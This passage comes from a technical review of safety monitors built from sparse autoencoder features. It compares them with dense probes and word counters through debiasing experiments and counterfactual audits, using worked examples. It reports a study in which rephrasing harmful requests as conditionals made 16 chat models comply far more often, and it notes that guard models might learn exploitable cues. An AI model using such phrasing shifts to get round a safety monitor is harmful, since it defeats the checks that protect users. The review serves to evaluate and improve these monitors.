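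In the table, the worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, all 55 features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 other features removed | 84% | 58.5% |
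| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Gendered words deleted, classifier at layer 4 | 86.5% | – |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Deleting words at layer 1 worked as well as SHIFT with retraining and required no SAE. It worked less well at layer 4, the layer SHIFT used, and a developer with only one-sided data would have had no obvious way to know that layer 1 was better. Still, the result suggests that many of the features SHIFT removed were word detectors. Removing only the 45 features from later in the model also helped, but some of those may detect words too.

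In a comment on the critique, Marks accepted that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task. The experiment still showed that zeroing the features removes enough information to stop the classifier from relearning gender. But Marks worried that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks called the results without embedding features "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally, and suggested comparing it with word deletion on other tasks, such as product reviews.

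Marks also pointed to an advantage of SHIFT over deleting words, which requires a developer to know which words are the problem. SHIFT needs no labelled data for the unwanted concept, and someone reading the features may notice a cue that nobody had suspected. The biographies did not test this, because the researchers had deliberately built gender into the data. The formatting and question-mark features are better evidence, since both surprised the people who found them.

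Researchers now use a version of this task, described in *Aligned Training* (2026), as a standard test of SAEs. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports that a change in SAE training raised scores on the test by 7.5 percentage points with 80 active features per token and by 11.8 points with 160, although dense probes still did better on OOD data. When a few words carry the unwanted concept, a higher score may mean only that the SAE has cleaner features for those words.

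### Penalising the classifier's weights

Removing a feature may achieve little if other features carry the same information. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, therefore also put a penalty on the classifier. They used activations from the language model Mistral-7B and an SAE that they had fine-tuned on the task data. A second language model read the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly. If a feature had a clear meaning that was not strongly relevant to the task, they treated it as unintended. They then trained a logistic regression to minimise

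$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\big(y, f(x_+)\big) + \beta \sum_{i \in U} \lvert \theta \cdot w_i \rvert .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $x_+$ is the activation vector with the unintended features subtracted, $U$ is the set of those features, $w_i$ is the vector of feature $i$, $\theta$ is the classifier's weights, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the classifier's weights point along an unintended feature.

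Suppose the language model marks one feature as unintended but misses another with almost the same meaning, and their vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9. If the first feature is subtracted, the classifier can still use the second. With the penalty method, a weight of 1 along the second vector is penalized by $0.9\beta$, so the classifier can no longer avoid the penalty by switching features.

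Wu and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot requests from a different source than the training data. Its F1 was 41.0 without the method and 50.4 with it, while the best general-purpose penalty reached 44.8. Subtracting the features without penalising the weights did not help, giving an F1 of 40.8. Subtraction alone may have worked in the biographies because a few words carried most of the information about gender.

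The comparison between methods is more informative than the scores, which are inconsistent with the other reported figures. Wu and colleagues report that 7.33% of the requests are toxic and that accuracy is 75.6%. With those figures, F1 for the toxic class cannot exceed 38.

The method also depends on which features the language model labels as relevant. It rejected a feature that responded only to the word "According" and another about household repairs. It kept a feature that responded to questions about taking a bomb onto a plane, but also to a question about fees for checked bags. A classifier with a large weight on that feature could flag ordinary questions about air travel, and the penalty would not prevent this.

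### Cues that a monitor can't discard

Gender is irrelevant to the difference between a professor and a nurse, so a developer can remove it entirely, but an alarming word is often part of the evidence for harm. In the four-prompt example, removing the "killing" feature or deleting the word from the text would stop the false alarm about the Python process, but the monitor would then miss the question about killing a neighbour. The monitor has to keep the feature and learn when to discount it, which requires both features that respond to the context and harmless training prompts that contain the word.

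*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar limit for a method that does not use an SAE. The method looks for spurious directions in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Its mathematical guarantee gives no useful bound when the cue is naturally linked to the task, as "kill" is to harm.

Removal is better suited to irrelevant cues such as formatting. For these cues, it has an advantage over adding harmless examples, which can overcorrect. For example, Toxic-BERT was biased against identity terms, and Debiased-BERT ended up biased in the other direction. A removed feature is always zero, so it can't raise or lower the score, although related features still can.

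### Detecting with a probe and explaining with features

Since dense probes usually detect harm better and features are easier to read, a developer might use both. Rahman proposes such a system, InterpGuard. A dense probe decides whether to flag a prompt. For flagged prompts only, an SAE breaks the activations down into features, and the system describes the most active ones using labels from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of sparse features. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. In 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten most active features had a label related to safety.

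The 98% figure is weak evidence about why the probe flagged those prompts. A request for poison will probably activate a poison feature whether or not the probe's score depends on it. A harmless question about poisons may activate the feature too, and Rahman gives no matching figure for harmless prompts.

A better explanation would show how much each feature contributed to the probe's score. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the part of the score that depends on the activation vector splits exactly into two terms:

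$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x}).$$

$w \cdot \hat{x}$ is a constant plus a contribution from each feature, which equals the feature's strength times the dot product of its decoder vector and the probe's weights. Karvonen and colleagues choose which features to remove using a similar product, but they replace the feature's strength on one prompt with the difference between its average strengths in the two classes.

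Suppose a prompt activates a poison feature at strength 8 and a question-mark feature at strength 2, and their overlaps with the probe are 0.05 and 1.5. Strength times overlap gives a contribution of 0.4 for the poison feature and 3 for the question-mark feature. A list ordered by strength would put poison first, although the probe flagged the prompt mainly because of its question mark. If the prompt was harmless, a reviewer who saw the list might mistake a false alarm for a sound decision. Such a probe is quite possible, since *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes for a concept often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

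The last term of the equation is also a problem for InterpGuard, because it comes from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so no feature can explain it. If SAEs discard directions that matter for detecting harm, as Rahman argues, this term may account for much of the probe's score, and a list of features would leave that out.

Even a feature that did contribute can have a misleading label. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labeled as detecting third-person singular verbs. The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written to match the label did not activate it. A reviewer would therefore need to see the texts that activate a feature as well as its label, and to check whether removing the suspected cue from the prompt changes the probe's verdict.

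## Testing a feature monitor with changed words and constant meaning

A developer can test a suspected cue by editing it out of a prompt and checking whether the verdict changes. Counterfactual evaluation applies this idea to a large set of texts. The tester changes one property of each text, such as a group's name, the grammar or the purpose of a request, and compares the classifier's scores before and after. The method needs only scores, so testers can use it to compare feature monitors, dense probes and word counters directly.

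### Edits that should leave the score unchanged

The simplest edit swaps one identity term for another. Garg and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. To measure such differences over many sentences, they defined the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a text $x$, let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of versions with a different identity term, and let $f$ be the classifier's score from 0 to 1. Then

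$$\mathrm{Gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \mathrm{Unif}[\Phi(x)]}\,\lvert f(x) - f(x') \rvert,$$

which is the average absolute difference between the original's score and the scores of its edited versions. The gap for a dataset is the average over all texts that have such versions.

The same classifier scored the sentence at 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If these and "straight" are the only swaps, the gap for the sentence about gay people is

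$$\frac{0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94}{4} = 0.78.$$

On real harmless comments of up to ten tokens, the average gap was 0.140. Garg and colleagues then trained a version that replaced every identity term on a list with the same placeholder. The gap fell to zero for terms on the list, but for other terms it was 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the original classifier. Equal scores can still be wrong. This version gave the sentences about gay and straight people the same score of 0.61, so it would wrongly flag both at a threshold of 0.5.

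Testers should also count how often an edit changes the verdict. Ghimire found that toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" at 0.90. The classifier flags both sentences at a threshold of 0.5, but only the one about the Muslim at 0.7.

Paraphrases, dialect rewrites and translations should also leave the score unchanged. The dialect pair in the table comes from Ghimire, and the others are invented.

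| Edit | Original | Edited version | Correct effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | Suggest a gift for my Buddhist neighbour. | Suggest a gift for my Muslim neighbour. | none |
| Paraphrase | How do I kill a frozen Python process? | How can I stop a Python process that has hung? | none |
| Dialect rewrite | She is at the library studying. | She at the library studying. | none |
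| Translation | The weather is nice today. | Il fait beau aujourd'hui. | none |
| Change of intent | How do I kill a frozen Python process? | How do I kill a sleeping neighbour? | large rise |

### Edits that should change the score

A classifier that gives every text the same score has no gap, so an audit also needs pairs like the one in the last row, which share an alarming word but differ in intent.

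*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two open guard models trained on many such pairs. For every narrow type of harm in a written policy, a language model wrote harmful requests and harmless twins. Each twin keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but has one of nine legitimate purposes, such as asking a legal, historical or clinical question. The collection from which the developers drew their training data contains 155,769 harmless twins. They kept each pair, with all its translations and variants, in the same data split. Otherwise a model could have been trained on a harmful request and tested on its twin, and the result would partly have measured whether it recognised the topic.

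The twins do not completely isolate intent. Questions about history or law have their own vocabulary, so a classifier could learn that "history of" means harmless, and an attacker could exploit this. The developers reduced a related risk by adding the same disguises, such as role play or an educational pretext, to both harmful and harmless requests. Anyone who tests a monitor on such pairs should still check how well words alone separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

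Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) ran a check of this kind in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, scoring 182 unsafe and 182 harmless conversations with a fixed list of 113 risky words, 27 word stems and 41 phrases. At the lowest threshold, the list flagged 59.3% of the unsafe conversations and 50.0% of the harmless ones. At the highest, it flagged 18.1% and 4.9%. Some harmless conversations shared a scenario and much of their wording with an unsafe one. At the lowest threshold, the list flagged 84.4% of the harmless conversations from the source of these matched pairs.

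A monitor that does well on these conversations must therefore use more than the listed words, but it could still be using other words. Schwarz's word counter reached an AUROC of 0.96 on matched requests after training on similar pairs, so a fixed word list is not a sufficient text-only baseline. The audit should include a word counter trained on the same examples as the monitor.

### The same request in eight grammatical forms

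Grammar can be a cue even when the content words stay the same. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) started with 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects. They had a language model rewrite each command in seven other forms, including a statement, a conditional, a passive question and questions in the past and future tenses, and checked samples of each form by hand.

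They then gave the harmful requests to 16 chat models, with ten attempts per request, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was harmful. The conditional was the most effective form for every model, raising the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points compared with commands.

A simple probe of harmfulness was much more stable. Klerings and colleagues trained it only on the activations for commands, and it was about 70% accurate on new requests in all eight forms. They conclude that the models still represent harm when the grammar changes but don't always act on it. The evidence is limited because the rewrites keep most of the content words, so a probe that relied on those words would be just as stable. Testing a word counter on the same requests would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The probe could also have made errors on different requests in each form,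 so its stable accuracy doesn't show that its scores were stable.

The most relevant result for feature monitors involves a sparse feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, labelled as responding to imperative verbs and commands. Amplifying this feature made the model refuse every non-imperative harmful request that it had previously answered. Amplifying randomly chosen features made it refuse 18% of these requests on average. Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests it had answered, depending on how they were phrased.

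A developer who selects features by comparing refused and answered prompts could easily pick this one. The resulting monitor would score a command higher than a conditional with the same meaning. Klerings and colleagues did not build such a monitor, but their rewrites would expose the fault.

### When an edit changes more than it should

Some identity swaps change how toxic a text is. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in the common insult "That's so gay" makes it less toxic. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They concentrated on harmless comments, where they expected fewer of these pairs. One classifier, trained to give equal scores after every swap, even asymmetric ones, missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught. By one author's judgement, 27 of those comments had an asymmetric counterfactual.

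Changing a single word can also produce a strange sentence. If "Christians" becomes "Jews" in "Christians go to church", then "church" should become "synagogue". *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing several identity-related words together. The edits should otherwise stay small, because added text can have its own effects. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that putting a prompt in a wrapper or adding context changed the set of active features more than local edits did.

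An edited text may get a different score just because it is unusual. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, controlled for this in an audit of filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts into five English dialects, which gave 23,080 pairs. They also added random typing errors to the original prompts until the misspelled versions were about as far from the originals, as measured by a text encoder, as the dialect versions were. If a filter's scores change only because the text is unusual, the errors should change them as much as the dialect does.

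One filter, NSFW-T, flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell by 7.5 percentage points for Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues conclude from the typing errors that the filters respond to features of the dialects themselves. OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer harmful prompts in African American and Jamaican English than in standard English, which an audit that used only harmless prompts would have missed.

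Replacing words one at a time can't reproduce a dialect, because much of the difference is grammatical. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measures how strongly six language models prefer to continue a text in standard English. Sentence structures such as the double negative in "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. The paper also cites earlier findings that machine-made dialect understates the effects of real dialect, so its data starts with 17,479 real tweets, which a language model translated into standard English and then back into African American English.

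The translation back helps to detect changes of meaning. Let $y^{\mathrm{dialect}}$, $y^{\mathrm{standard}}$ and $y^{\mathrm{back}}$ be a classifier's labels for the three versions. The paper measures

$$P\left(y^{\mathrm{dialect}} = y^{\mathrm{standard}} \mid y^{\mathrm{dialect}} = y^{\mathrm{back}}\right),$$

using only tweets whose back-translation native speakers judged natural. When Gemma-3-27B labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral, agreement was 0.849 without this screening and 0.866 with it, a difference smaller than the stated uncertainty. At least for this model, translation errors don't seem to explain most of the disagreement. However, the screening also discards tweets on which the classifier is unstable for other reasons, so it could hide some of the bias.

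Rewriting models can add cues of their own. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the word "exhausted" became "tired as hell" in the African American English version. A filter might react to the mild swearing instead of the dialect. They translated all the dialect prompts back into standard English and found negligible differences in toxicity and meaning. But that translation could remove the swearing along with the dialect, so the check might miss the added swearing.

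The HaloGuard developers had a similar problem with translation. In an early design they translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to associate non-Latin script with danger. It classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty. Translating both prompts in each pair removed the link between script and label. The developers also found that a translation model had refused one request in Swahili, and their pipeline had stored the refusal as a harmless prompt.

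People should therefore check at least a sample of the pairs, and the people who check dialect pairs should speak the dialect. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

### A worked audit

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer trains three classifiers on the same examples: a feature monitor that applies logistic regression to 32 max-pooled features, a dense probe, and a logistic regression on word counts. Each classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmful and flags the request if that probability is above 0.5. The developer prepares 200 pairs for each kind of edit and adds 20,000 ordinary harmless requests. The harmful requests and the harmless ones with alarming words come from the pairs with opposite intent.

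| | Feature monitor | Dense probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap, identity swap | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Average gap, paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average gap, dialect rewrite | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Average rise from harmless to harmful intent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | 40% | 20% | 70% |
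| Harmful requests flagged | 80% | 85% | 70% |

The feature monitor is slightly steadier than the dense probe under paraphrase and dialect rewriting, but it is much worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of the same words. The word counter can barely distinguish them. With 200 pairs, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference from the probe's 20% is unlikely to be chance. Measuring rates near 0.5% requires a larger sample, because 200 ordinary requests would produce only one false alarm on average.

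Now suppose that a service receives a million requests, that 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and that 1% of the harmless ones contain alarming words. There are then 1,000 harmful requests, 9,990 harmless ones with alarming words and 989,010 ordinary ones. For the feature monitor, the expected number of false alarms is

$$0.005 \times 989{,}010 + 0.40 \times 9{,}990 \approx 8{,}941.$$

| | Feature monitor | Dense probe | Word counts |
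|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 800 | 850 | 700 |
| False alarms | 8,941 | 6,943 | 11,938 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 8.2% | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| False-positive rate over all harmless requests | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

Because harmful requests are rare, most alarms from all three classifiers are false. The overall false-positive rates look low and similar, although the word counter flags 70% of harmless requests that contain alarming words and the dense probe flags 20%.

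### Finding the cause of a failed pair

The feature monitor's average gap of 0.12 for identity swaps could come from small changes in every pair or large changes in a few. Suppose that 40 of the 200 pairs, all with the word "Muslim" in the edited version, have a gap of 0.60 and the rest have none. The developer can take one of them, the request for a gift, and compare the features. The monitor's probability depends on the total evidence $z = b + \sum_i w_i f_i$, so the change between the two versions is exactly

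$$z(x') - z(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\big(f_i(x') - f_i(x)\big).$$

| Feature label | Weight | Strength with "Buddhist" | Strength with "Muslim" | Change in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious groups | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Threats of violence | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Religious extremism | 0.6 | 0 | 6 | +3.6 |

With an offset of −3.5 and the other 29 features inactive, the evidence rises from −3.0 to 0.6 and the probability from 0.05 to 0.65. The feature labelled "religious extremism" causes the whole change. The developer can then test that feature on harmless sentences that contain "Muslim" and on descriptions of extremists from other religions. If it is active only on the sentences with "Muslim", its label is wrong and the monitor should not use it. If it is active on both sets, removing it could make the monitor miss some harmful text, which the pairs with opposite intent would reveal.

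When the wording changes, a dense probe's score changes by $w \cdot (x' - x)$, a sum over thousands of unlabeled entries. An SAE can also split this change into contributions from individual features, but part of it may come from the SAE's reconstruction error.

When a monitor fails on a pair with opposite intent, the developer checks whether the feature activations differ between the two texts. If the same features are active at the same strengths for a frozen process and a sleeping neighbour, the monitor cannot distinguish them, and changing the weights will not help.

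Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether such readings predict how the verdict changes when the text changes, using classifiers that recognise AI-written text from sparse features. They calculated each feature's average contribution to the verdict, then had a language model rewrite texts to remove only what the feature's label described. The correlation between the calculated contribution and the actual change in the verdict was 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on a more varied collection.

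The rewrites also shifted features they did not target. For one classifier on the varied collection, the targeted feature shifted by 0.25 on a normalised scale, but the other features shifted by 0.22. When the classifier used only features with accurate labels, the shifts were 0.63 and 0.27, respectively. A tester should therefore compare all the features after an edit, not just the targeted one.

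Reading the features also revealed cues in single words and punctuation. One feature responded to the word "thorough" and was active in 79,708 AI-written reviews but only 9,606 human-written ones. Dugan and colleagues point out that a consistent habit of AI writing may be legitimate evidence for their task, so someone still has to decide which cues to allow.

A feature can fail a paraphrase test for reasons unrelated to meaning. In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch off because a few others overtake it, even if its own strength hardly changes. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features in GPT-2 stay active after a paraphrase. In a small SAE, common features stayed active 99.8% of the time and rare ones 65.0%. In a larger SAE that also allowed more active features, the figures were 95.6% and 58.5%. Allowing more active features made the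 rare ones less stable, because more of them lay close to the cut-off. Among the active features nearest the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, and a feature for a particular crime would probably be active far less often. A developer who sees a feature vanish can check its value before the TopK step. If the value barely fell, the SAE's selection rule caused the problem, and a different SAE may fix it without changing the training prompts.

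### No published audit of identity terms or dialect

No one seems to have published an audit of how safety monitors built from sparse features treat identity terms or dialects. Two searches of a major preprint server found none as of early December 2026, although such searches can miss work. It is therefore unknown whether these monitors have the biases that auditors found in toxicity classifiers.

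The closest work on language is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes a toxicity classifier made from at most ten sparse features. The features came from English examples, and the best versions had an F1 above 0.90 on new English text. The dataset, which has 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages, can show whether the features still work in another language, but only translated pairs would show whether the same message gets the same score.

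The nearest precedent for identity terms is Wong and colleagues' study of Toxic-BERT, although its features did not come from an SAE. The study supports using a short list of features in such an audit. Identity words made up 27% of the word clouds for toxicity in the sparse version of the classifier, but only 7.5% in the original dense version, even among the ten features with the largest weights.

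Much of the material for an audit already exists. Kim and colleagues have released their dialect prompts, HateCheck includes matched sentences about different groups, and there are public SAEs for several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The main gap is dialect pairs for chatbot requests, since Kim and colleagues' prompts describe images and the real African American English texts are tweets.
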